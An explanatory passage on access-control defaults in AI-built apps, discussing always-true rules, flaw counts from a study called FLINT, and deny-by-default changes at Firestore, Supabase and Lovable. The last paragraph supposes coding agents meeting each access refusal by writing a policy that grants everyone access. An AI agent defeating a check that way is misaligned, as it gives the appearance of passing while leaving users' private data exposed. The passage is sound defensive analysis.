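Requiring a rule by default doesn't make the rule correct. An agent can still write `() => true`, which lets everyone in, just as `using (true)` does in a database policy. Of the new flaws FLINT found, a required rule might have prevented many of the 40 that had no check, but it would have done little for the 41 that checked the wrong record. Those proportions come from popular open-source projects and may differ in AI-built apps.

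Some platforms have moved towards denying access by default. Firestore's production mode starts with access denied, and Supabase's 2026 change withholds general permission to use a new table until somebody grants it. Lovable's documented changes after Wiz shared its research were less direct. It published a security guide for builders and gave its model new instructions about secrets in client code. Those instructions may keep passwords out of the browser, but they don't add a role check on the server. Wiz doesn't report measuring the effect of either change.

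Supabase's change would be easier to evaluate because it reached new projects gradually. Supabase could compare projects created in the same week with and without the new default, and count how many tables with private data a stranger could read or change. It should also count always-true policies, because if agents respond to each refusal by granting everyone access, nearly as many tables will be open even though fewer are left open by oversight.
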